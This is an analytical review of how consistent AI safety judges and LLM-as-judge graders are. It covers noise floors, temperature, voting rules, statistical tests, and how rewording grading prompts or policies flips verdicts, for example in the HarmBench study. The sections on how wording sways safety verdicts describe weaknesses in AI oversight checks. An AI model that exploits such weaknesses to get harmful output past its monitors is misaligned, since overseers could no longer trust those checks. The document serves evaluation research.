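Setting the temperature to zero reduced but did not eliminate inconsistency in the two judges tested in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026). The study had two older OpenAI models choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.3% of one model's choices and 13.9% of the other's went against that model's majority choice for the question. At temperature zero, with ten trials per question, these figures fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. The study tested judgments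 of quality rather than safety, and it deliberately paired answers of similar quality. It also varied the order of the answers, so some of the inconsistency may be a response to the order rather than random.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) sent each of its prompts ten times to two newer models at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical text 98.5% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only 58.5% of the time. Verdicts probably vary less than the wording does, because differently worded answers can contain the same verdict.

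Some recent models no longer let users choose the temperature. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 return an error if a request sets any temperature other than the default, according to Anthropic, and Rohlfs and colleagues note that GPT-5 has no temperature setting either. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) used models to grade students' programming homework five times. GPT-4.1 at temperature zero gave 15 of 23 students the same total every time, while GPT-5 at a temperature of 1 did so for three. This suggests that losing the setting may make grades less consistent, but the two models differ in other ways too, so temperature may not explain the whole gap.

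### A test of Japan's evaluation tool

In September 2025 the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) released an open-source tool for evaluating the safety of AI systems. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found that the tool called its judge without setting a temperature, so the judge ran at the provider's default of 1.0. On items near the line between pass and fail, verdicts disagreed in up to about half of 20 identical runs, which is the most that a pass-or-fail verdict can vary.

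Setting the temperature to zero made verdicts flip less often but did not eliminate the flips. One or two of the seven borderline items stayed unstable even under forced greedy decoding, which limits the judge to the most likely word at each step. The tests used 690 calls across two providers, three model tiers and five sampling configurations.

All seven items were borderline, so the result doesn't show how often judges flip in general. Seven items are also too few for a precise estimate, even for borderline cases. If the seven were a random sample of such cases, finding two unstable ones would be compatible with a true share of unstable items anywhere from 4% to 71%. Repeated runs can also miss instability. An item that flips on 5% of runs has a 36% chance of not flipping in 20 runs.

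The study shows that a safety tool can pass a response in one run and fail it in another. How much this matters depends on how the verdict is used. If 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 responses are equally likely to be marked pass or fail on each run, the measured harmful rate will typically change by only about half a percentage point between runs, because most of the flips cancel out. But if a developer holds back a release whenever a particular item fails, one flipped verdict can change whether the release goes ahead.

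A verdict that combines many smaller ones is more likely to change between runs. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on open scientific problems, passes a submission only if it passes every relevant rubric item, so one changed rating can reverse the result. Suppose a response should pass ten criteria, and the judge has a 2% chance of wrongly failing it on each. If these errors are independent, the response will fail overall in about 18% of runs.

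### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is how often a judge changes its verdict when given the same input again. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured it for several safety judges in *Style Over Substance*, a study of what makes verdicts flip. They used 600 chatbot replies, half of them harmful and half refusals. Most judges graded each original reply three times at temperature zero, and the noise floor was the share of replies that did not get the same verdict all three times.

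| Judge | Noise floor |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.5% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4.8% |

The figure for Llama Guard 4 comes from repeated grading of altered replies, because its hosting service did not allow the standard test. For DeepSeek-Chat, the floor was higher than every effect the study measured, so Zhou and colleagues drew no conclusions about what influences its verdicts.

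These noise floors are much lower than Tamba's near-random verdicts would suggest because a set of harmful answers and refusals contains few close calls, while Tamba's figures come from borderline items. A noise floor depends on both the judge and the texts, so an evaluator should measure it on the texts the evaluation will use.

The measured rate of disagreement also depends on the number of runs. If a judge gives its less common verdict on a text with probability q, two runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). Three runs fail to match with probability 3q(1 − q), which is 1.5 times as high. So if three runs fail to match on 1.5% of texts, two runs will differ on about 1%, or six in 600.

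### Testing whether a change matters

To find out whether a new grading prompt changes verdicts, an evaluator can grade the same responses with both prompts and count the flips in each direction. These counts are invented:

| | New prompt: harmful | New prompt: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt: harmful | 262 | 22 |
| Old prompt: harmless | 8 | 308 |

The measured harmful rate has fallen from 47.3% to 45.0%. The 570 responses that kept their verdict say nothing about the direction of the change, so the exact McNemar test ignores them. It asks how often chance would split the other 30 at least as unevenly as 22 to 8 if each flip were equally likely to go either way. This is the same as tossing a fair coin 30 times:

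p = 2 × P(8 or fewer heads in 30 tosses) ≈ 0.016

A split this uneven would happen by chance about once in 60 tries, so the new prompt has probably made the judge more lenient.

Grading the same responses with both prompts makes the test far more sensitive. If the evaluator had graded 600 responses with the old prompt and a different 600 with the new one, the rates could easily have differed by more than five points by chance, which would have hidden a real change of 2.3 points.

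The McNemar test detects a change only when flips in one direction clearly outnumber flips in the other. If the 30 flips had split 16 to 14, p would be 0.86. The new prompt would still be changing individual verdicts, though, because a judge with a three-run floor of 1.5% should produce only about six flips in 600 when the prompt stays the same.

Zhou and colleagues therefore also require the whole confidence interval of a flip rate to lie above the floor before they count it as a real effect. Here 30 flips in 600 is 5%, with an interval of roughly 3% to 7%, so the change would qualify. For judges with a floor above zero, they also test directly whether more verdicts flipped after the change than differed between repeat runs. In their most important comparisons, they graded the altered versions three times too, because a change can make a judge less consistent as well as more or less strict.

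An evaluator who tries many changes will probably find one that seems to work by chance. With nine independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37% if none of the changes has an effect. Holm's correction, which the study uses, requires the smallest of the nine p-values to be below 0.05/9 (0.0056), the next below 0.05/8, and so on. If the invented prompt's p-value of 0.016 were the smallest of nine, it would no longer count as significant.

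### What repeated votes can fix

The obvious remedy for random flips is to run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. Suppose a judge wrongly flags a harmless text in 10% of runs. With three independent runs, the majority is wrong if exactly two runs flag the text (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%) or if all three do (0.1³ = 0.1%). The error rate on this text falls from 10% to 2.8%.

If the judge has misunderstood the policy and wrongly flags another harmless text in 90% of runs, the same calculation gives a 97.2% chance that the majority vote will also flag it. Voting makes the judge's usual verdict more likely, whether or not that verdict is right. In the comparison described earlier, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most advice in regulated fields unsafe, and it would probably have done so after any number of votes.

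Other voting rules change how strict the judge is. This table compares majority voting with a rule that flags a text only if every run does:

| Chance that one run flags the text | Majority of 3 | All of 3 | All of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 34.3% | 16.8% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 72.9% | 59.0% |
| 99% | 99.97% | 97.0% | 95.1% |

Majority voting doesn't help when the judge is evenly split on a text, and it helps very little when the judge is nearly evenly split. This is why Yagubyan found that it took 11 votes, on average, to match a judge's 50-trial verdict with 95% probability. Three votes would have been enough if the judge had gone against its majority verdict at the average rate of about 14% on every question. But it never did so on about a third of the questions, and on 28% it did so more than a fifth of the time. Extra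 votes are most useful for texts where the first few disagree. If the judge remains split after that, reporting the count, such as "flagged in 6 of 11 runs", preserves useful information.

### Fewer false alarms at MagicSchool

MagicSchool uses AI judges to review responses after the fact for failures such as mishandling a student in crisis, giving false information or praising poor work too much. Over six months, the judges made 2.5 million evaluations and reported 140,000 failures, more than the company's analysts could usefully read. The company had a second model check those failures, and it confirmed 6% of them.

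Rohlfs and colleagues describe three changes to 21 of these evaluators. For most of them, the company now runs the judge three to five times and flags a text only if every run finds a failure. It stops as soon as one run passes the text, so most texts still need only about one run. It chose the best judge for each evaluator from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. It also softened most of the rubrics, so that a response fails only for a clear and serious fault. Under the old rubric for excessive praise, a response could fail for three flattering phrases close together. The new one requires at least five, and the praise must also visibly crowd out the teaching.

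The company tested the evaluators on 2,482 artificial cases. Before the changes, they raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were correct (0.6% precision). Afterwards, they raised 88, of which 43 were correct (49% precision). They also caught all 570 failures in a separate set of deliberately egregious ones. Before the changes, the weakest evaluator had caught 73%.

The company made the changes together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Partial evidence suggests that repeated runs were not the main cause. In an early trial on three evaluators, requiring three unanimous runs instead of one cut flags by about 40%, whereas the full set of changes cut them by 98%. Five evaluators still use a single run, including one for reading level whose flag rate fell from 11.28% to zero. The company's records suggest that the new rubrics were the main source of the improvement. If so, most of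 the false alarms were systematic, and more runs under the old rubrics would have left many of them in place.

The gain in precision is also less certain than it appears. The company chose its settings using the same 2,482 cases it reports results on, so performance on new cases may be worse. It also checked the two sets of flags differently. People reviewed all 88 later flags, but fixed rules dismissed some of the earlier 4,002.

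The perfect score on egregious failures is even weaker evidence. Each evaluator had only 12 to 79 such cases, and catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%. The cases were also easy, because the company dropped any that its reviewers considered borderline and kept a case only if several AI judges agreed that it was a failure. A test set built this way can't reveal the failures that AI judges tend to miss.

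A unanimous rule is most likely to do damage with moderate failures. If a judge recognises a real failure in 90% of runs, a rule that requires five out of five runs to agree will catch it only 59% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues accept this for a system that helps staff decide what to fix and records split verdicts separately, but say the rule would not suit front-line moderation.

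## How far does rewording the grading prompt move the measured rate?

MagicSchool softened its rubrics because it wanted different verdicts. Rewording a grading prompt can also change many verdicts when the policy stays the same and the evaluator expects only the few flips that any rerun would produce. In one experiment, a chatbot's measured harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across 12 judge prompts that all defined harm in the same way. Other experiments found much smaller effects, partly because they contained fewer borderline responses.

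### Twelve prompts for one judge

The experiment in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) used HarmBench, a public set of 400 requests for harmful help. Six chatbots answered each request once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers with each of the 12 prompts, giving 28,812 verdicts. Under every prompt, an answer counted as harmful if it gave specific, actionable information that enabled the requested behaviour, and as not harmful if it refused, redirected the user or stayed general.

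Zhang wrote 12 prompts, three for each combination of two choices. The first choice was whether to have the judge break the response into separate claims and call it harmful if any claim was dangerous, or give a single overall assessment. The second was whether to give the judge a persona, such as a senior AI safety evaluator, or only state the task. The three prompts for each combination differed only in surface wording.

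| Chatbot | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Swing across all 12 prompts (points) | Largest swing from surface wording (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 18.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 17.1 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 13.8 | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 | 2.1 |

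If a safety standard required a rate below 10%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would pass with three of these prompts and fail with nine.

The planned differences between prompts mattered less than their surface wording. Prompts for an overall assessment gave an average rate of 13.6%, against 10.7% for claim-by-claim prompts. Leaving out the persona raised the average from 11.4% to 12.9%. But DeepSeek's rate was 13.3% with one prompt and 33.3% with another, even though both prompts used a persona and a claim-by-claim assessment.

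Most of the strictness came from the prompts numbered version 3. Averaged over the six chatbots, the measured rate was 17.0% with version 3, 11.0% with version 1 and 8.4% with version 2. Zhang notes that the version 3 personas describe a "seasoned content safety specialist", but the version 3 prompts without a persona were just as strict, so the persona wording can't be the whole explanation. One of those prompts begins "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric", which doesn't sound much harsher than the alternatives. Several words changed at once, so we can't tell from the experiment which ones were responsible. If we leave out version 3, DeepSeek's rate still ranges from 13.3% to 31.8%, but the largest swing from surface wording drops from 20.1 points to 11.5.

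Random flips are an unlikely explanation for swings this large. Zhang ran each prompt once, so the study has no noise floor, but random flips go in both directions and mostly cancel in a rate. Unreadable verdicts are a smaller worry too. They made up 3.6% to 5.4% of the total for each prompt, too few to produce most of a 24-point swing. (The paper's own check on this point seems to use data from a different run, since it gives GLM-5 a swing of 6.4 points instead of 18.6.)

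The study's main limitation is that it has no human labels, so we can't tell whether DeepSeek's true rate is closer to 13% or 37%, or which prompt an evaluator should prefer. Zhang concludes only that benchmarks are under-specified, not that they are wrong.

### Copyright accounts for most of the swing

A quarter of the HarmBench requests ask for copyrighted text, and the rate on those requests swung by 39.6 points. No other category moved by more than 5.4. To see how much each category could move the overall rate, we can multiply its swing by its share of the 400 requests:

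| Category | Requests | Swing (points) | Largest effect on overall rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 39.6 | 9.9 |
| Misinformation | 65 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| Illegal activity | 65 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| General harm | 22 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Harassment | 25 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Averaged over the six chatbots, the rate ranged from 5.7% with the most lenient prompt to 17.6% with the strictest, a difference of 11.9 points. Copyright requests account for between 9.2 and 9.9 of those points, or roughly four fifths, because the other six categories together can account for at most 2.7. Without the copyright requests, the average rate would have moved by at most about 3.5 points.

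This estimate is approximate. Zhang's average rates for each category imply an overall rate of 9.4%, but the rates for each prompt average 12.2%, so the two sets of figures may not come from exactly the same verdicts. Averages can also hide rates that rise for some chatbots and fall for others.

Zhang suggests that copyright's rate moved so much because people can reasonably disagree about the responses, for example when a chatbot paraphrases a protected text. The shared definition of harm probably made this worse. "Specific, actionable information" is a sensible test for instructions on committing a crime, but it is little help in deciding whether three paraphrased verses of a song are harmful, so small cues in the wording may have swayed the judge. Cybercrime had an average harmful rate of 15.0%, close to copyright's 17.5%, yet its rate moved by only 3.5 points. A category therefore does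 not become unstable just because many of its responses are harmful.

If copyright also accounted for four fifths of the change in DeepSeek's measured rate, about 77 of its 100 copyright responses would have been graded harmless under one extreme prompt and harmful under the other. An evaluator could prevent much of that by adding a sentence or two to the grading prompt on what counts as reproducing a protected work.

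### Wording can do more than change strictness

In Zhang's results, prompting the judge to go claim by claim lowered DeepSeek's average rate from about 30% to 23% but raised MiniMax's from 0.4% to 2.8%. This doesn't fit the simple threshold model described earlier, in which a new prompt makes the judge stricter or more lenient, so every chatbot's rate should move the same way.

MiniMax's increase was only about ten responses in 400, but it was consistent. Its rate was at most 0.5% under all six overall-assessment prompts and above 0.5% under five of the six claim-by-claim prompts. One possible reason is that a claim-by-claim judge can pick out a single dangerous sentence in a reply that otherwise refuses, while an overall assessment treats the reply as a refusal. But a long reply may also seem harmful as a whole although no single claim in it does. Nobody has checked this against the responses.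 Whatever the reason, an evaluator can't convert results from one prompt to another by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

### Rankings, rates and correlations

Many readers of a benchmark care more about which chatbot is safer than about the exact rates. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are reversed. Six chatbots make 15 pairs, so swapping one pair lowers tau from 1 to 13/15, or 0.87. Zhang's average tau across the 12 prompts was 0.89, so two prompts typically disagreed about at most one pair.

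The rates can therefore change enormously while the ranking stays the same. These are the results from two of the persona prompts:

| Prompt | MiniMax | GPT-4.1 | Kimi | Sonnet | GLM-5 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, version 2 | 0.5% | 3.2% | 3.9% | 4.8% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Overall assessment, version 3 | 0.5% | 5.2% | 17.7% | 21.9% | 22.1% | 37.4% |

The order is identical in both rows, so tau is 1, and the Pearson correlation between them is 0.93. But the average rate triples, from 5.7% to 17.5%, and DeepSeek's lead over GPT-4.1 grows from 10 to 32 percentage points.

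A correlation doesn't show how far rewording a prompt moves the average or spread of its results, because calculating it removes both. We subtract each prompt's average from its results and divide by their spread, so adding 20 points to every result, or doubling every result, leaves the correlation unchanged.

The same thing happens with scores for individual responses. Suppose a judge scores harm from 0 to 100 and labels everything above 50 harmful. If a new prompt adds ten points to every score, the old and new scores correlate perfectly, but every response that used to score between 41 and 50 is now labeled harmful. Correlation does fall when it compares yes-or-no verdicts. If one prompt flags 10% of responses and another flags those plus another 20% of all responses, the correlation between their verdicts is 0.51. An evaluator who reports a high correlation should therefore say whether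 it compares scores, verdicts or chatbots' overall rates.

Changing the grading prompt can reverse the order of chatbots with similar rates. Zhang drew 1,000 random resamples of the HarmBench requests and counted how often at least two of the 12 prompts put a pair in opposite orders. GLM-5 and Sonnet reversed in 83.6% of resamples, Kimi and Sonnet in 67.9%, and GPT-4.1 and Kimi in 55.8%. These percentages make the rankings seem less stable than they are, because a resample counts as a reversal even if only one prompt gives a different order from the other 11. In the original data, Sonnet had a higher rate than GLM-5 with two prompts and the same rate with one, while Kimi had a higher rate than Sonnet with only one. DeepSeek was last with every prompt. Zhang also describes MiniMax as reliably the safest, but MiniMax and GPT-4.1 reversed in 51.5% of resamples.

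Rankings were less stable in some of the tests in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026), which ranked four models with five equivalent prompts on several tasks, none of them about safety. For the quality of replies in everyday dialogue, the ranking never changed and tau was 1.00. For correct answers to reading-comprehension questions, tau was 0.18, and one model placed anywhere from first to fourth. Yet the judges' individual verdicts were more stable on factual questions than on dialogue. The reading-comprehension ranking probably changed more because capable models get nearly all the questions right, so their scores are close together and a few changed verdicts can reorder them.

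An overall score can also barely change even when many individual verdicts do. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts. Rerunning the same judge moved the overall score by about one point out of 100 but changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts. Between the first two runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 in one model's favour and 49 in the other's, so the changes nearly cancelled out. Adding a sentence that described the task as coding assistance moved the score by half a point and changed 23.3% of outcomes, only slightly more than a rerun did. Most changes came from near-ties. A rerun changed 43.4% of outcomes that had been exact ties, but only about 5% of those with a large margin.

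A model's rank could still change even when its score was stable. Yorke placed one of the models on a leaderboard with 27 others after each of three identical runs, and it ranked 11th, 7th and 11th because several of the others scored within two points of it.

### Rewordings that people checked

Zhang's prompts share a definition of harm, but no independent readers confirmed that the prompts mean the same thing. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested judges on records of AI agents' actions, using rewrites of a written safety policy. Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points, including what it prohibited, which exceptions it allowed and who bore the burden of proof. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three annotators found no change on any point.

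Some rewrites changed the grammar and others replaced words with synonyms. A third kind moved the exceptions out of the individual rules and into a section at the front. Weng and colleagues then subtracted the noise floor, measured here as the share of pairs of identical runs that disagreed. The last two columns show the flips that remain, in percentage points:

| Judge | Noise floor | Extra flips, all equivalent rewrites | Extra flips, exceptions moved |
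|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Of the three kinds of rewrite, moving the exceptions flipped the most verdicts for GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. In one case, moving an exception earlier changed the verdict even though the exception was unrelated to the agent's actions. Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee, also flipped 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe.

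GPT-5.6-sol, the only large frontier model in the test, had no extra flips at all. This is encouraging, but a noisy judge can hide a real effect. If a judge calls a text unsafe with probability p under one wording and q under another, then comparing two wordings produces more disagreement than rerunning them by:

(p − q)²

When a rewording raises the chance of an unsafe verdict from 50% to 60%, the expected rate on such texts rises by ten points, but the share of runs that disagree rises by only one point. When it turns a certain "safe" into a certain "unsafe", both increases are 100 points. Counting extra flips can therefore greatly understate a shift in the measured rate if the judge was already undecided. GPT-5.6-sol's verdicts could have shifted somewhat without showing up in the table.

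Still, these judges' rates can't have shifted as much as Sonnet's did in Zhang's experiment. A rate can't change by more than the share of verdicts that flip, and the largest share was about 14% before subtracting noise, for DeepSeek with the exceptions moved. Any flips in opposite directions would cancel out, making the change in the rate smaller still.

In half of the main set of records, the human label depended on how strict the standard was. Weng and colleagues found that on the clear cases alone, the four smaller judges still had 2.7 to 6.5 points of extra flips, about as many as on all the records, so cases that people agree on can still be hard for a judge model.

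The paper also reports that 18% to 43% of flips, depending on the judge, were "unreasonable", meaning that an equivalent rewrite reversed a clear case. These percentages are shares of flips, not of all verdicts, and they include random flips, so they are less alarming than they sound. GPT-5.6-sol scored 31% even though it had no flips beyond the random ones.

A judge's sensitivity to rewording also depends on the policy. GPT-5.4-mini had the fewest extra flips of the four smaller judges with the original policy and the most with a different one. Rewording can also stop a judge from giving a readable verdict. Gemini produced malformed answers in 153 comparisons, and counting those as flips would raise its figure from 7.6 to 26.6 points.

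### Paraphrase tests outside safety

The widest test of rewording so far, *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), covers 25 judge models but no safety task. It uses 880 items with existing human labels. The judges decided whether a statement was correct, rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, chose the more relevant of two passages, or chose the better of two responses. Each judge saw each item four times, twice with each of two wordings. The effect of rewording is how much less often a judge agrees with itself across the two wordings than when the same wording is repeated.

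| Task | Average loss of agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Coherence, five-point scale | 18.1 |
| Coherence, reduced to high or low | 7.4 |
| Factual accuracy | 5.7 |
| Choice between responses | 4.5 |
| Relevance | 3.4 |

Much of the instability in the coherence ratings comes from the five-point scale. A judge with five labels has more neighbouring options to choose from, and most of the changes were by a single point. Reducing the ratings to high or low removed nearly three fifths of the instability. A safety benchmark that grades harm on a fine scale is therefore likely to have more changed ratings than one with two labels, though its average grade may not change more.

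Among three sizes of the same Qwen model, the larger ones were not consistently more stable. The newest Gemini judge lost 1.6 points on factual accuracy, while an older one lost 10.0. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not conclude that newer models are better, because the models also differ in family, size and training, and because one recent Llama model did worst of the 16 judges they could fully compare.

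In the first version of the test, since withdrawn, two supposedly equivalent instructions gave the same answer opposite meanings, so judges that understood both instructions appeared inconsistent. The rebuilt test checks for this automatically, but no independent reader, human or AI, has confirmed that the instructions in each of its 40 pairs ask for the same judgment.

In a study by Subasic and colleagues, annotators rated the paraphrased prompts as closely equivalent. Ten annotators then followed the prompts themselves, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.80. For AI judges, agreement was 0.89 when they reran the same prompt, but between 0.24 and 0.40 across prompts, depending on how the results are averaged. The prompts led to different mistakes but about equally many, so the choice of prompt made almost no difference to how well the judges' scores correlated with human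 ratings. On three datasets, the best of the five prompts had correlations of 0.44, 0.49 and 0.49, and the original prompt had 0.42, 0.47 and 0.49.

Results from smaller tests vary. Yagubyan found that a second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%, and the answers were chosen to be close in quality. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) found that a judge gave the same verdict on 92% of 300 conversations after a change to its instructions and output format. Other judge models agreed with that judge on 77% to 90% of the conversations. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), a slight change to the prompt moved about 30% of scores by one point, but agreement with human ratings stayed about the same.

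### A more reassuring comparison

The best evidence that wording matters little comes from *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), which, unlike Zhang's study, had human ratings. Between 10 and 15 people rated each of about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 others for toxicity, on a scale from 1 to 7. Ten AI models rated the same sentences with three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales, for a total of 120 judge designs per task. The average design differed from the human average by only 0.11 points.

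That figure measures each design's overall bias, its average rating minus the human average, in which errors on individual sentences can cancel out. The typical error on a single sentence was 0.37 points for sentiment and usually more than 0.5 for toxicity. The judges still came much closer to people's toxicity ratings than two widely used toxicity classifiers, which rated sentences 0.8 to 1.0 points too low.

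Changing the rating scale shifted toxicity ratings the most, by up to 0.93 points. These shifts came mostly from a scale that ran from −3 to 3. A judge may treat zero as "neutral" and give it to a harmless sentence, but zero is the midpoint and converts to a 4 out of 7. More detailed prompts reduced this problem and, on average, cut the bias in toxicity ratings from 0.21 points to 0.12.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that the choice of model matters most. Model choice did determine whether a judge tended to rate too high or too low, but changing the scale moved toxicity ratings slightly more on average (0.19 points against 0.15). In Zhang's data, the prompt version had a larger effect than the choice of judge. Changing the version moved Sonnet's average from 8.4% to 17.0% harmful. In an additional run, GLM-5 graded the responses with the version 3 prompts and found 14.2% harmful. It was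 more lenient than Sonnet, which had found 17.0% with the same prompts, a difference of about three points. GLM-5 would look like the strictest judge only if its rate were compared with the 7.9% for Sonnet and 8.6% for MiniMax, which came from other prompts.

Their other task was to decide whether answers to 600 very difficult exam questions were correct, given the official answer. This is grading for correctness, not safety. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, and the amount of detail in the prompt barely affected that. It did affect which mistakes they made. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that consist of accepting a wrong answer:

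leniency = wrong answers accepted / (wrong answers accepted + right answers rejected)

Leniency fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest. With 21 errors in 600 verdicts, that is the difference between accepting 17 wrong answers and accepting 11. (The accuracy figure is probably a little flattering, because the judges' own near-unanimous verdicts served as the correct label for 553 of the 600 answers.)

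### How the results fit together

A change in leniency affects the measured rate only as much as the judge's errors allow. If e is the share of verdicts that are wrong and L is the leniency, then the measured share of correct answers is too high by:

e × (2L − 1)

When a judge grades 3.5% of answers wrongly, a drop from 81.3% to 52.4% in the share of those errors that are lenient lowers the measured share of correct answers by about two points. With a 20% error rate, the same drop would lower it by nearly 12 points. A judge that checks answers against an official solution makes few errors, so its measured rate stays steady even when a new prompt greatly changes the kind of error it makes. The rate can move much more when a judge decides whether a paraphrased song is harmful, because it makes more errors on that task.

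The share of borderline cases also seems to affect how far rewording moves the rate. For all but 47 of the 600 exam answers, at least 90% of the judge designs gave the same verdict. Varying the level of detail in the prompt changed 17.5% of verdicts on those 47 answers, compared with 2.5% across all 600. Zhang's experiment may have had a larger share of borderline cases, since copyright alone made up 100 of its 400 requests.

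The two studies also measure different things. A small average deviation from human ratings can't rule out a large shift in a yes-or-no rate, because it doesn't show how many scores lie near the threshold. In the threshold model, adding 0.11 to every harm score would raise the average by only 0.11, but it would change the verdict on every response that had scored just below the threshold, which could be none or 300 in 1,000.

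Some of the gap may be due to the judges, since Zhang's main result comes from one model, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten, several of them newer. Nobody has yet tested this by giving the newer models Zhang's 12 prompts and responses. On present evidence, an evaluator can expect rewording to move the rate by a few points when the policy clearly covers nearly every response, and by 20 points or more when it leaves a large category undecided.

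### Averaging over several prompts

An evaluator could use several wordings and combine the results. Subasic and colleagues tried this with five prompts. The average score correlated with human ratings at 0.54 or 0.55 on each of three datasets, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for the best single prompt. Accepting a score only when more than half of the prompts agreed on it raised the correlation to between 0.55 and 0.63, but that rule drops the items on which the prompts disagree, which are probably the hardest. Subasic and colleagues also note that some of the gain may come simply from judging each item five times. Averaging three different judge models also helped in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tests, cutting the deviation from human ratings by more than a third.

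None of these results involved a yes-or-no safety verdict. An average also still depends on which prompts the evaluator wrote. DeepSeek's average rate over Zhang's 12 prompts is 26.2%, but it falls to 21.5% without the four version 3 prompts. Averaging cannot establish whether a paraphrased song should count as harmful, so for copyright the evaluator has to write a clearer rule.

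## How do framing, stated stakes and the rules supplied change a verdict?

A verdict should change when an evaluator changes the policy, but not when they change something irrelevant in the grading prompt. Judges often fail both requirements. Weng and colleagues argue for testing the two together, because a judge that ignored its instructions would look perfectly stable if tested only on irrelevant changes.

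Besides equivalent rewrites, one study tested a strict and a lenient version of the same policy. Both covered the same risks, but the strict version counted any violation and the lenient one only clear and significant violations. Five judges applied both versions to 200 records of AI agents' actions. Between the two versions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 32% of its verdicts, Gemini 3 Flash 35%, GPT-5.6-sol 59%, GPT-5.4-mini 61.5% and DeepSeek V3.2 70.5%. As expected, all but one of the 516 changes were from unsafe under the strict version to safe under the lenient one.

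These judges respond to the policy, though perhaps not by the right amount. If the human label depended on strictness for half of these records, as in the main set, a judge that agreed with people would have changed about 100 verdicts. Haiku changed 64 and DeepSeek changed 141.

Weng and colleagues conclude that judges react about as strongly to cosmetic changes as to real ones, which holds up better for small changes in meaning than as a general claim. Softening "must not" to "should avoid" flipped 4.9% of Haiku's verdicts beyond the noise floor, while moving the exceptions to the front, which left the policy unchanged, flipped 6.4%. The general claim is overstated, since even the most disruptive equivalent rewrite, a change of grammar judged by Gemini, flipped only 10.4% of verdicts beyond the noise floor.

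### Toxic or non-toxic?

An evaluator can ask a judge whether a text is toxic or whether it is non-toxic. A judge that answers yes to one question should answer no to the other. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, put both kinds of question to 14 models. The models judged whether 1,000 texts were toxic, whether 300 responses gave concrete help with a prohibited goal, whether 1,000 answers were true and whether 1,000 sentences were grammatical. A pair of answers counted as a contradiction if both were yes or both were no. These are the rates for seven of the judges:

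| Judge | Toxicity | Help with a prohibited goal | Average of all four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3.2% | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 | 2.1% | 10.7% | 5.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.5% | 10.2% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2% | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 41.1% | 23.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.9% | 12.7% | 26.4% |

Random variation explains little of this, at least for GPT-5-mini, which changed its answer on only 0.8% of items when asked the same question three times. Small models mostly did worse, but Qwen 2.5 7B contradicted itself on only 5.7% of the toxicity items. The larger 14B version did so on 70.9%, more often than random guessing would.

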